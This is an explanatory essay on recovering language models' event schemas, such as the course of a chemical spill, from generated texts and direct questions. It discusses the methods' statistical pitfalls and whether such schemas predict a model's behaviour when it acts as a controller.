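# Recovering language models' beliefs about how accidents and attacks unfold, and testing them against behaviour

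## Event schemas, world models and what faithfulness means

An event schema is the general pattern of a kind of event: its typical steps, their order, which steps are parts of others, and who and what takes part. People rely on such patterns all the time; someone who hears of a leak at a chemical plant, for example, expects an alarm, an evacuation and eventually an inquiry. For decades, artificial intelligence researchers wrote event schemas by hand or extracted them from news archives. Since about 2022 they have also obtained them from language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage.

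Suppose a safety analyst has sixty accounts of a chemical spill, all from one language model. In most of them a tank leaks, an operator raises the alarm, the site empties and investigators arrive. The analyst can extract a schema from these accounts, called a recovered schema because it comes from a model's output, and it will describe the texts. It is less clear whether the schema also describes what the model expects to happen in a spill, and even less clear whether it would help predict what the model would do if a company put it in charge of the valves. These claims need different evidence, but it is easy to infer one from another because the same sixty accounts seem to support all of them.

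### From scripts to graphs

In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the script to account for what people know about everyday situations. They defined it as "a predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation", and their program SAM used scripts to understand text. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, published the same year, divided a restaurant visit into four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting) with roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier. The script explains why a reader accepts "the waitress" in a story with no earlier mention of one, and why the reader assumes that the customer sat down even if this is never stated. Scripts can branch. In a cafeteria, for example, the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it, but the branches rejoin at eating and paying, the events that make it a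 restaurant visit.

Schank wrote each script from the point of view of one role, so the cook's restaurant script differs from the customer's. For Schank, a script both lets a reader predict what comes next in a story and gives an actor a routine to follow without thinking. His example is a bear in a forest where a bees' nest regularly yields honey. The bear gets fed by repeating what it did last time. A bear new to the forest has no script and must plan from general knowledge about finding, reaching and taking things. A restaurant regular's expectations and actions match so closely that one word can describe both, but a language model's expectations and actions may not match.

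Writing scripts by hand takes too long to cover much of the world. In 2008 Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, learned a simpler structure from about a million newswire documents. Their narrative chain is a partially ordered set of events that share one participant, the protagonist ("partially" because some pairs of events have a fixed order and others have none). Each event is a verb together with the protagonist's grammatical role. To decide which events belong together they used pointwise mutual information,

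$$\mathrm{pmi}(e_1,e_2)=\log\frac{P(e_1,e_2)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)},$$

where the numerator measures how often the two events share a participant. The score is positive when they do so more often than chance would produce. Given someone who pleaded, admits something and had a court convict him, the program's top candidates for a further event were *sentenced*, *paroled* and *fired*. A separate classifier then put the events in order.

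Chambers and Jurafsky tested the chains with a task they called the narrative cloze, in which a program ranks candidates for an event hidden from a news story. Over 740 such gaps, the correct verb ranked 1,160th on average out of roughly 9,000. A baseline that counted verbs in the same document, whether or not they shared a protagonist, ranked it 1,826th. Using the protagonist therefore helped considerably, but the program was still far from predicting the missing event. Chambers and Jurafsky offered the task only as a way to compare methods and did not claim that people could solve it.

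A chemical spill has no single protagonist. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) linked types of events through several shared participants at once, again using news documents. *The Future is not One-dimensional* (2021) aimed to recover schemas for complex events, such as disease outbreaks and chemical spills, which consist of many smaller events and have several actors, intertwined timelines and more than one possible outcome. The schema was now a graph with probabilities, which could also predict how a developing situation would continue.

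These methods needed a stock of documents on every new topic. In *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction*, Dror, Wang and Roth (2022) removed that requirement by having GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write the news stories and how-to articles, then extracting the schema from those. This approach assumes that a model writing about a situation follows an implicit pattern, or latent schema, which many texts together can reveal. Latent schema sampling makes that assumption explicit.

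In *Open-Domain Hierarchical Event Schema Induction by Incremental Prompting and Verification*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prepared reference schemas for scenarios including a chemical spill. A reference schema is one that people have written or corrected, and researchers score recovered schemas against it. In the chemical spill schema, a chemical accumulates and then escapes into the environment, and the spill causes further hazards such as fire. A few more steps, added here for illustration, complete a small schema. In response to the release, an operator raises the alarm, a crew closes the valve that feeds the leak and managers evacuate the site. A fire may break out, or the chemical may reach a river. Regulators investigate afterwards.

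The graph for this schema has several kinds of connection. A temporal arrow runs from the release to the response, and a part-whole arrow runs from the response to the closing of the valve. Li, Zhao and colleagues use part-whole arrows for containment, so the valve closes within the time and place of the response, not after it. Fire and river pollution are grouped under OR, which Dror and colleagues use for events that can happen together but need not. Closing the valve and evacuating the site are grouped under AND, because both happen and neither has to come first.

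Dror and colleagues insert an AND where the generated texts disagree about the order of two events, because they interpret this to mean that the events are simultaneous or that their order does not matter. They thus record a disagreement among texts as a fact about spills. The disagreement could equally mean that the model has no settled expectation about the order, or that the order matters and half of the texts have it wrong.

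### What the accounts are a sample of

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works through the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard rule for the whole: multiply together the probabilities of all its tokens, each one taken given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens this comes to

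$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2).$$

Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on one prompt usually give different accounts. Nucleus sampling, a common method, draws only from the more probable tokens, which makes unusual accounts rarer than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

If 54 of the 60 accounts contain an evacuation, the analyst can estimate that this model, with this prompt and these settings, writes an evacuation about 90% of the time, with a standard error of about four percentage points. The analyst can't use this figure to estimate how often real spills lead to evacuations. Newspapers seldom report a leaking drum that somebody mops up within the hour, so a model could reproduce the news perfectly and still include evacuations far too often.

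Later training also changes the sample. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They drew 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts. In the RLHF versions, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of a prompt's continuations, on average. Whole phrases recurred word for word and in the same order, a pattern the base models did not show. The RLHF versions were also worse at predicting documents by other writers, and further training on such documents did not close the gap.

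The models in that comparison were from the Llama 2 and OLMo families and are several generations old, so the 60% figure may not hold for current systems. The warning still applies, though. Sixty accounts from a chatbot may resemble each other because the model has a firm expectation about spills, or because its training has narrowed the way it writes about anything.

### One world model, opposite actions

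Here, a world model gives the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of the next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and an action $a$. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) traces how researchers extended it to systems whose states and actions are text. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) uses the same formula and counts anything from the bounce of a ball to the movement of a stock price as knowledge of the world. A language model can have a world model without a separate component for it. Its implicit world model is whatever in it determines which events it expects to follow others.

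A policy gives the probability $p(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in a given state $s$. Zhu's fuller version makes the action depend on the agent's task and everything it has observed so far, because an agent rarely sees the complete state.

The two can vary independently. For example, suppose a leak has been detected and the two possible actions are closing the valve, which stops production, and keeping the plant running. The numbers below are invented.

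| Controller | Chance of containment if the valve closes | Chance of containment if the plant keeps running | Probability that the controller closes the valve | Chance of containment overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.865 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.235 |
| C | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.50 | 0.865 |

Controllers A and B have the same world model, including the same beliefs about what the valve does, but they do opposite things, perhaps because A's task is to protect the site and B's is to meet a delivery date. We could not tell which controller is which from their shared expectations, however much detail we had.

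The last column comes from averaging over actions:

$$p(s' \mid s)=\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Zhu points out that a predictor that ignores the current action averages over whatever behaviour its data contain. An analyst who finds "leak, then containment" in 86.5% of accounts cannot tell A, for which the valve is decisive, from C, for which it makes no difference.

A schema that includes closing the valve is more useful, because the analyst can count how the accounts end with and without that step. But operators in the stories may leave the valve open because their leaks are small, which would make inaction look safer than it is. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting the effects of actions, especially for unfamiliar interventions and over long periods.

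### The model as observer and as actor

A further difficulty is that the person who closes the valve in the stories is a character. When a language model writes an account of a spill, it is outside the sequence of events and predicts the operator's decision as it predicts the wind and the actions of the fire brigade. When a company connects the model to the alarm and the valves, the model acts within the sequence, and its output changes what happens next.

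Zhu describes how one network can be both a policy and a world model. Observations and actions are written as a single string of tokens, so predicting the next action amounts to a policy and predicting the next observation amounts to a world model. The same weights may therefore produce both the sentence "the operator closed the valve" and the command that closes a real valve. But the two probabilities need not be equal, because they depend on the preceding text, and a request for a news story has little in common with a sensor reading and a list of available commands. A model that writes convincing accounts of negligent operators has shown that it can predict negligence, which a careful controller also needs to do.

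Putting the story in the first person does not settle whether the model is describing events or acting in them. Schank's restaurant script takes the customer's point of view, but readers still use it to follow somebody else's dinner. A prompt that casts the model as the operator and asks for the next step comes closer to the actor's position, but the answer is still a description unless something happens as a result.

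Learning to predict can help a model act. *Predicting vs. Acting* presented the two as competing abilities, at least where prediction means predicting arbitrary text, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a benefit from a narrower kind of prediction. After reinforcement learning to predict how a computer environment would respond to commands, a model also did better on tasks in which it had to act. On recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a recipient. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing table alone would not help, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the table, so it turned to the list of recipients. The version without this training got the prediction wrong.

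Here a better forecast produced a better action, but the task had already fixed the goal for both versions, which was to make the mail server work. In the spill, the analyst wants to predict the decision whether to stop production at all, and the valve's effects are not enough to predict that.

### Accuracy, stability and faithfulness

Predicting what happens with the valve from the sixty accounts requires inferring a schema from the text, a belief from the schema, and an action from the belief. "Belief" here can only mean the model's implicit world model, because philosophers and engineers dispute whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. A mistake at any step makes the prediction unreliable.

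A schema is accurate if it agrees with what happens in the world. Agreement with a reference schema is a proxy for accuracy, and is only as good as the people who wrote the reference. A model could give an accurate schema in one context and depart from it in others. For example, when asked for an investigator's report, it might produce a sequence that matches the accident records, in which corrosion develops slowly, the alarm comes late, and an operator then shuts the valve. When asked for a news story, the same model might describe an explosion but no corrosion, and in a simulated control room it might leave the valve open.

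Stability is agreement between the schemas recovered from one model under different wordings, genres and samples. It is the easiest property to measure because it requires neither accident records nor a control room, but for the same reason it is the weakest evidence of faithfulness. A model might end every account, in every genre, with a calm evacuation inside ten minutes. If real evacuations are slow and confused, and the model fails to sound the alarm when it has one, its schema is stable but matches neither real events nor the model's own behaviour. *Predicting vs. Acting* found repeated skeletons among samples from the same prompt, which shows how part of this could happen, but the study did not compare different wordings or genres.

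Faithfulness to behaviour is agreement between what the recovered text implies the model would do and what the model does. It can hold even when the schema is unstable and false. Suppose that under one wording the model writes accounts in which the operator hoses the spill towards the river, and under another it writes accounts in which he waits for the spill to evaporate. Suppose also that both accounts end well, though in reality neither would. If the model, when put in control, hoses under the first wording and waits under the second, its accounts predict its behaviour well. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to let the model control the valves than a correct account of how spills usually go.

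Studies of schema recovery test the step from text to schema, and studies that vary the questions or decode a model's internal activations test the step from schema to belief. Testing the step from belief to action requires experiments in which the model acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses small grid worlds to estimate separately an agent's beliefs, the values it attaches to actions and its preferences among those actions. It traces some failures to how the agent turns available information into action.

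## Recovering a schema from many generated texts

A single account of a spill mixes what usually happens in spills with chance details. Lawley and Schubert (2022), in *Mining Logical Event Schemas From Pre-Trained Language Models*, give the example of a story in which someone goes to school, takes an exam and waves to a friend. A general schema of a school day should leave out the wave, but nothing in the story marks it as incidental. They therefore had a language model write many stories on the same topic and kept what recurred.

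Latent schema sampling relies on the model following a latent schema as it writes. If it does, events that belong to the schema should turn up in many samples and incidental ones in few. Lawley and Schubert allow for several latent schemas and for deviations from them, and suppose that the prompt determines which ones apply. They started from this hypothesis and did not test it. An event can also recur for other reasons, some of which come from the method itself.

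Researchers counted events across stories before language models could write stories. *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021) describes how Boyang Li and colleagues had crowd workers write simple accounts of the same social situation. Li's team grouped similar sentences into events, then learned which events come before others and which exclude each other. Replacing the crowd with a language model saves a lot of work, but the accounts then all come from one model instead of many people.

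Asking the model for the events directly would be quicker still. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, tried this with the models of the time and got lists with events missing, irrelevant, repeated or out of order. They needed further models to filter and reorder the events. Comparing many texts should reduce the effect of mistakes that differ from one text to the next.

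### Writing the accounts

Lawley and Schubert began with ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories, and kept the 500 whose vocabulary was closest to that of a classic children's reader. GPT-J, a freely downloadable model with six billion parameters, named one to three topics for each story, such as "going to a store". It then wrote a set of new stories on each topic, prompted with example stories about baseball, showers, plants and school. The examples were five sentences long. A story of that length has room for about five events, so it may leave out an event simply because others took up the space.

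They set the temperature, which controls how predictable the choice of each token is, to 0.4. As *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves, sampling at temperature $T$ amounts to raising every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.4 the exponent is 2.5, which turns a 70/30 choice between two tokens into about 89/11. The effect accumulates, so an account that takes the more common branch at five such points goes from 17% of samples to 57%. This suits Lawley and Schubert's purpose, which was to bring out the stereotypical features of a situation, but not an analyst who wants to know how often spills in the model's accounts end badly.

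The 89/11 figure applies to single tokens, though, and a model can begin an evacuation with many different words. Suppose that after the alarm it writes an evacuation 70% of the time, split equally among seven opening words, while the other 30% of accounts all continue with the same word. Temperature 0.4 favours the 30% word so strongly over each of the 10% words that evacuations fall to about 31%. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) explains that sharpening token by token differs from sharpening whole texts, because the probabilities for whole texts take into account everything that could follow each token. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a case in which raising the temperature makes the output less varied over part of the temperature range.

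Sampling at temperature 1 avoids these distortions, but a frequent detail may still have little to do with the situation. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words, including "Elias" and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, occurred in 88.3% of them. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text models first learn from, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data, the examples of preferred answers used in later training. Latent schema sampling would treat the lighthouse as central to the situation, though it may only come from one small dataset.

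*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers and found that the generated stories resembled each other more than the human ones did. Changing the temperature did not meaningfully reduce this similarity. Both studies concern fiction, where the prompt leaves almost everything open. A request for an account of a chemical spill leaves less open, so the effect may be smaller.

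An event's frequency among a model's samples may also differ from the probability the model gives when asked. For example, a model that puts the chance of a fire at 30% might include one in quite a different share of its texts. *Sample What You Say* (2026) addresses this mismatch between described and sampled distributions, and cites evidence that language models are poor random number generators, especially after training towards human preferences.

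Lawley and Schubert also checked each story against a list of 375 "inappropriate" words. When a story contained one, they drew another, and continued until they had the number they wanted. For stories about baseball this hardly matters. For an armed attack or a fatal accident it could matter a great deal, because the most violent accounts may be the likeliest to contain a listed word. Suppose that 30% of a model's spill accounts include deaths, that half of these fail the filter and that all the others pass. After the redraws, only about 18% of the accounts include deaths:

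$$\frac{0.30\times 0.5}{0.30\times 0.5+0.70}\approx 0.18.$$

The analyst still has a full set of stories and cannot see how the filter changed it. Keeping the rejected drafts, or at least counting them, would show how much the filter removed.

Dror and colleagues wanted several kinds of document, so they gave GPT-3 three kinds of prompt. For news, they had it write 30 headlines about the topic, each followed by a matching story. For how-to texts, they asked it 30 times to describe how to do the thing in question. They also asked once for the steps, ending the prompt with "1." so that the model would continue with a numbered list.

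To choose among the 60 longer texts, they used a model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They kept the 30 texts whose vectors were closest in direction to the vector for the topic's name, and added the list of steps without ranking it. They generated both genres because the best source depends on the topic. For example, elections and pandemics are in the news, while planning a wedding seldom is.

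Selection by similarity favours typical texts. A story that begins with a leaking tank and then follows a court case is still about a chemical spill, but it will probably be less similar to the phrase "chemical spill" than a story that stays with tanks and valves. Selection is therefore more likely to remove late or unusual consequences before anyone counts them. It also determines the mix of genres. If 25 of the 30 selected texts were instructions, the schema might contain an orderly evacuation mainly because instructions describe what people ought to do.

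Dror and colleagues see it as an advantage that generated texts concentrate on the main events. For a bomb attack, one of their test topics, they divided the number of mentions of relevant events by the number of tokens and got 12.52% for the generated texts and 6.31% for real news articles. Denser texts make the main events easier to find, but the resulting counts come from documents that are tidier than real reports.

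### From sentences to events

Two accounts seldom describe an event in the same words, so each method needs a rule for deciding whether "the operator shut the valve" and "a worker closed off the pipe" refer to the same event.

Lawley and Schubert translated every story into Episodic Logic, a formal notation that treats each event as an object with its own properties. They matched parts of the story to several dozen handwritten protoschemas, which are simple behaviour patterns a small child might know, such as eating food to relieve hunger. Then they replaced particular people and things with variables, so that "Jenny" became "a girl" and "her friend's house" became "a house". This gave one schema per story, which still contained every detail.

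The protoschemas add knowledge that did not come from the language model. For example, the published schema for "going fishing" includes the goal of not being hungry. That goal may have appeared in GPT-J's fishing stories, but the protoschema for eating already contains it. Someone studying GPT-J's expectations would need to separate what came from its stories from what came from the protoschemas.

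To combine the stories, Lawley and Schubert represented each step by vectors for its verb and its participants, which places "the boy eats cake" near "the girl eats pie". For each step, they ranked the steps of all the other stories by similarity and kept those above the largest drop in similarity. They then merged any groups that shared a member. This can chain together steps that have little in common. For example, "the crew closes the valve" may join "the guard closes the gate", which joins "police close the road", until the schema has a single step in which somebody closes something. The method can also fail to merge steps that describe the same event, as in the fishing schema, where the person cooks the seafood in two separate steps.

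Lawley and Schubert also treat participants in two steps as the same if their variables refer to the same person or thing in at least a quarter of the stories where they could. If nine spill accounts included both an alarm and a closed valve, and the same worker raised the alarm and closed the valve in three of them, the schema would assign both jobs to one person, even though two people shared them in the other six.

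Dror and colleagues used separately trained language tools. One finds events, including those expressed as nouns, such as "evacuation", and their participants. Another labels participants as people, organisations and so on. Others identify phrases that refer to the same thing, and determine which events come before or contain others. Two mentions count as the same event if the verbs match and the participants are of the same type. In the texts about a pandemic, "take precautions" therefore counted five times, although the subject was "residents" in two texts, "people" in two and "public" in one.

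Existing tools for ordering events were slow because they compared events two at a time, which could take up to two hours per topic. Dror and colleagues trained a faster model that reads the whole document at once. It scored an F1 of 0.768 on a temporal-ordering benchmark, compared with 0.821 for the best slower tool (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false relations). A relation enters the schema if it appears in at least two documents, so an ordering error that the model makes in two documents is included just like an order that GPT-3 wrote in two documents.

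*Learning Scripts as Hidden Markov Models* (2018) avoided this step by assuming that documents relate events in the order they happened, though it acknowledged that natural documents often do not. This assumption is a problem for news reports, where a sentence such as "three workers are in hospital after a tank leaked" mentions the hospital before the leak.

Newer systems can also use a language model for the extraction. *SCOPE and SCION* (2026) includes a baseline in which a model extracts events and roles from pieces of text, and these are then merged into a schema. This requires fewer specialised tools, but the extracting model has its own expectations about spills and may add an alarm that the account never mentioned. The analyst's counts would then reflect the expectations of both models.

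### Lists and chains of events

It is possible to skip the stories and have the model produce short lists. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, needed a standard sequence of events for the Cinderella story and for an ordinary day, which they used to classify sentences spoken or written by 1,100 people. They obtained each sequence by consensus clustering, as follows:

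1. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to list the main events in one sentence each. They did this ten times, in separate calls, at temperature 1.
2. For every pair of sentences, they asked the same model three times whether both described the same event, and averaged the answers.
3. They linked the pairs with an average above 0.5 and ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside and few between them. Each group was a candidate event.
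4. They kept an event if it appeared in at least seven of the ten lists, and arranged the events in their most common order.

This gave eight events for Cinderella and eleven for the day. The matching step is more flexible than comparing verbs, but it depends on how finely the model divides a story. Each question included one of the ten lists as an example and stated that no two items in it were the same event. If the example separates the alarm from the call to the fire brigade, the model may be more likely to separate them elsewhere. Nour and colleagues picked the example at random each time, which reduces the influence of any one list. They were building a tool for analysing human narratives and did not use the schema to draw conclusions about GPT-4o-mini. Ten lists of the events in a chemical spill might also agree much less than ten for Cinderella.

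Wadhwa, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Event Sequence Knowledge From Large Language Models*, removed the matching problem by fixing the vocabulary in advance. They took 50 kinds of newsworthy event, with a total of 202 labels, from Wikidata, a public database. Starting from one label, such as a workplace accident, they asked a model what usually follows. They then added the answer to the question and asked what usually follows both events. They continued until the sequence reached ten events or the model repeatedly answered outside the vocabulary. This produced 2,276 sequences with an average length of 5.7 events.

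They then searched the sequences for patterns with standard algorithms, including Generalized Sequential Pattern mining. A pattern's support is the number of sequences that contain its events in the same order, with or without other events in between. The algorithm finds single events with enough support, combines them into pairs, extends the pairs that also have enough support to triples, and so on. "Famine, mass migration, refugee crisis" had a support of 8, and "earthquake, tsunami, nuclear disaster" had a support of 6.

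A support of 8 is 0.35% of all the sequences, but this means little without knowing how many of them mention a famine. The second part of the analysis is therefore more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues fitted models that find a small set of earlier events that together predict a given event. In the generated sequences, the probability of a refugee crisis was 0.91 after a mass migration and a famine, and 0.31 after a mass migration without a famine.

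The fixed vocabulary introduces errors of its own, because the model has to pick something else or fail when the appropriate next event is not on the list. Eight of the 202 labels led to no sequence, and the analysis identified an unequal treaty as the event that influences the impeachment of a US president. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute such results to the limited vocabulary and find them mostly among rare events, which is a concern for anyone studying accidents. When they chose prompt examples similar to the event in question, the model often copied its answers from the examples, so they returned to a fixed and more varied set.

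South Africa after 1994 is cited as support for a pattern that runs from civil disorder to democratization to energy crises. A schema is supposed to describe what typically happens, and one historical case shows only that the sequence is possible.

### Twenty invented accounts

An invented example shows how much depends on the final counting and merging. Suppose that a model has written 20 accounts of a chemical spill, that the extraction made no mistakes and that the accounts follow five sequences:

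| Sequence | Accounts |
|---|---|
| release, alarm, valve closed, river polluted, inquiry | 4 |
| release, alarm, valve closed, river polluted, mayor's visit, inquiry | 3 |
| release, valve closed, evacuation, inquiry | 5 |
| release, alarm, evacuation, valve closed, inquiry | 2 |
| release, alarm, evacuation, fire, inquiry | 6 |

Which events belong in the schema? Dror and colleagues keep an event if it appears in more than one document, Lawley and Schubert if it appears in at least a third of the stories, and Nour and colleagues if it appears in seven lists out of ten. Applied to the same 20 accounts, the three thresholds give three different schemas:

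| Event | Accounts | More than one | At least a third | At least seven in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | kept | kept | kept |
| Inquiry | 20 | kept | kept | kept |
| Alarm | 15 | kept | kept | kept |
| Valve closed | 14 | kept | kept | kept |
| Evacuation | 13 | kept | kept | dropped |
| River polluted | 7 | kept | kept | dropped |
| Fire | 6 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Mayor's visit | 3 | kept | dropped | dropped |

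The lowest threshold keeps the mayor, who is probably incidental. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports a real example of such a detail, a bakery mentioned as a landmark in 16 of GPT-4's 100 continuations of a Kafka story. At that rate, a bakery would appear in about five of 30 texts and easily pass Dror and colleagues' test. The one-third threshold removes the mayor, but it also removes the fire, which appears in exactly the six accounts where nobody closes the valve. The schema then no longer shows what the model writes when the operator does nothing.

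With 20 accounts, chance alone can move an event across a threshold. The closed valve appears in 14 accounts, a proportion of $\hat p=0.70$. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of accounts and $z=1.96$ gives 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. Even if the model's true rate were exactly 0.70, a new set of 20 accounts would have fewer than 14 closed valves about 39% of the time, and the valve would then miss the strictest threshold. The interval covers only this kind of variation. It doesn't allow for a different temperature, filter or prompt.

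The next step is to put the events in order. Lawley and Schubert place one event before another if it comes first in more than half of the stories that contain both. Apart from the release, which always comes first, and the inquiry, which always comes last, the events above the one-third threshold give these counts:

| Pair | Accounts with both | First-named event comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, valve closed | 9 | 9 |
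| Alarm, evacuation | 8 | 8 |
| Alarm, river polluted | 7 | 7 |
| Valve closed, evacuation | 7 | 5 |
| Valve closed, river polluted | 7 | 7 |
| Evacuation, river polluted | 0 | none |

The majorities produce a graph with two branches:

- release → alarm → valve closed → evacuation → inquiry
- release → alarm → valve closed → river polluted → inquiry

None of the 20 accounts follows the first branch, although it looks like the normal course of a spill. The accounts in which the valve closes before the evacuation have no alarm, and in the two that contain all three events, the evacuation comes before the valve closes. Each arrow reflects a majority, but the majorities come from different accounts. The evidence for the arrow from the valve to the evacuation is also weak, at five accounts out of seven (Wilson interval about 0.36 to 0.92).

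Dror and colleagues build the longest timelines they can from the pairwise relations, and they would join this pair with an AND. They would then not be claiming that the valve closes first, but they would also discard the fact that five accounts have one order and only two have the other.

Majorities can even contradict each other. Suppose the order is alarm, valve, evacuation in a third of the accounts; valve, evacuation, alarm in another third; and evacuation, alarm, valve in the rest. Then the alarm comes before the valve in two thirds of the accounts, as does the valve before the evacuation and the evacuation before the alarm. The graph then has a cycle, which Lawley and Schubert's ordering rule does not resolve.

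The graph also does not show whether evacuation and river pollution are alternatives or can both happen in one spill, though they never occur together in the invented accounts. *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation* (2018) calls such alternatives tracks. For example, pleading guilty and pleading innocent lead to different events in a trial script, and these should never appear together in one trial. Boyang Li and colleagues looked for mutually exclusive events in crowd-written stories. Lawley and Schubert's merging procedure does not check for them, and an OR in Dror and colleagues' graphs still allows both events to occur.

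Pattern mining would show that the sequence is missing, because it counts support for whole patterns. "Alarm, valve closed" has a support of 9 and "valve closed, evacuation" has 5, but "alarm, valve closed, evacuation" has 0. An analyst who prefers the graph can run the same count on every complete path through it and print the result beside the path. A path with no support may still be a reasonable guess about how a spill could go, but it comes from the merging procedure and appears in none of the model's texts.

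## Recovering a schema by direct questions

An analyst can also skip the accounts and ask the model how chemical spills usually unfold. When Sancheti and Rudinger tried direct questions, they got lists with steps missing or out of order. Later models answer well enough for researchers to build large schemas from their answers, without having to extract and match events from stories. However, a model's answer about the order of two events can depend on which one the question names first, or on whether it uses "before" or "after".

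Li and colleagues, whose reference schemas include the chemical spill, regard an event schema as common knowledge that a model learns from its training text. Their method, INCSCHEMA, asks GPT-3 a long series of small questions. They compared it with a single request for the same model to write out the whole graph in a notation for drawing diagrams. INCSCHEMA produced about 53 events per scenario, compared with about 10 for the single request. With the single request, the model also tended to confuse "is part of" with "comes before". The two approaches did about equally well on everyday scenarios with five or six events.

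### Listing, expanding and checking

INCSCHEMA starts from the name of a scenario. A person can also supply the scenario's main phases, called chapters, which for a spill might be the release, the response and the inquiry. For each chapter, INCSCHEMA asks the model to list the major events. It treats each sentence of the answer as an event and assumes the events happen in the order listed.

INCSCHEMA then asks the model six questions about each event: what happened before, during and after it, what its steps are, and what its possible causes and consequences are. Asked about the alarm, for example, the model might add a sensor reading and a call to the fire brigade. INCSCHEMA adds a new event to the schema only if it is not too similar to an existing one, contains no specific names, numbers, places or dates, and belongs to the chapter. The model judges the last two points by answering yes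 or no. INCSCHEMA asks for a new list if the first has fewer than three events, and it stops adding events to a chapter at ten. Because of these limits, the size of the schema does not show how much detail the model could have given.

Some of the schema also comes from news articles. Li and colleagues put three passages from articles before each question and told the model to base its answer on them. They used several passages so that the model would generalise, but it sometimes copied details from one article, which is why they needed the test for names and dates. An analyst studying the model's own expectations should leave the passages out. When Li and colleagues did so, the match with their reference schemas changed only modestly.

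In the last stage, INCSCHEMA checks every pair of events within a chapter, which makes 45 pairs for ten events.

### Yes to "before" and yes to "after"

The obvious way to check the order of two events is to ask the model directly, for example whether the alarm happens before the evacuation. In pilot tests, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to answer yes both when asked whether one event happened before another and when asked whether it happened after. It also gave incompatible relations for a single pair of events, which is like saying that closing the valve is part of the response and also happens after the response has ended.

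INCSCHEMA uses three questions to distinguish order from containment: whether event A starts before event B, whether A ends before B, and whether A lasts longer than B.

| Relation recorded | A starts before B? | A ends before B? | A lasts longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes before B | yes | yes | not needed |
| A comes after B | no | no | not needed |
| A is part of B | no | yes | no |
| B is part of A | yes | no | yes |

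Li and colleagues define a part as contained in both time and space, but the three questions cover only time. Closing the valve counts as part of the response because it starts later, ends earlier and takes less time than the response as a whole. A rain shower that starts and stops during the response would get the same three answers, even though it isn't part of the response.

Overlapping events are harder to order. Suppose a tank leaks from 10:00 to 10:30 and the evacuation lasts from 10:10 to 11:00. The leak starts first and ends first, so by the table it comes before the evacuation, although the two overlap for 20 minutes. Li and colleagues intended to leave overlapping events unconnected, and they assigned such pairs their own combinations of answers. One combination, in which A starts before B, does not end before B and does not last longer than B, is impossible, because an event that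 starts earlier and does not end earlier must last longer.

The wording may be part of the problem. "Does the leak end before the evacuation?" could refer to the start of the evacuation instead of its end. On that reading, the answers that indicate overlap become possible, but closing the valve would no longer qualify as part of the response. The benchmark *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) has models sort events once by start time and once by end time. The leak would come first in both lists, so the lists would not reveal the overlap either. An analyst needs to ask separately whether the leak ends before the evacuation starts.

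The three questions do not cure the tendency to say yes. For that, INCSCHEMA looks at the probabilities the model gives to "yes", "no" and "unknown" as its next token, and averages them over several versions of the question. It asks whether the alarm starts before the evacuation, whether the evacuation starts before the alarm, and whether the evacuation starts after the alarm. With only two versions and no "unknown", the score for "A before B" would be

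$$s(A,B)=\tfrac12\Big[P(\text{yes}\mid A\text{ before }B?)+1-P(\text{yes}\mid B\text{ before }A?)\Big].$$

Suppose a model would put 60% on the alarm coming before the evacuation if it had no bias, but its bias towards yes adds 30 percentage points to the probability of every yes. It then answers yes with probability 0.9 to "alarm before evacuation" and 0.7 to "evacuation before alarm". The score is (0.9 + (1 − 0.7))/2 = 0.6, so the bias cancels out.

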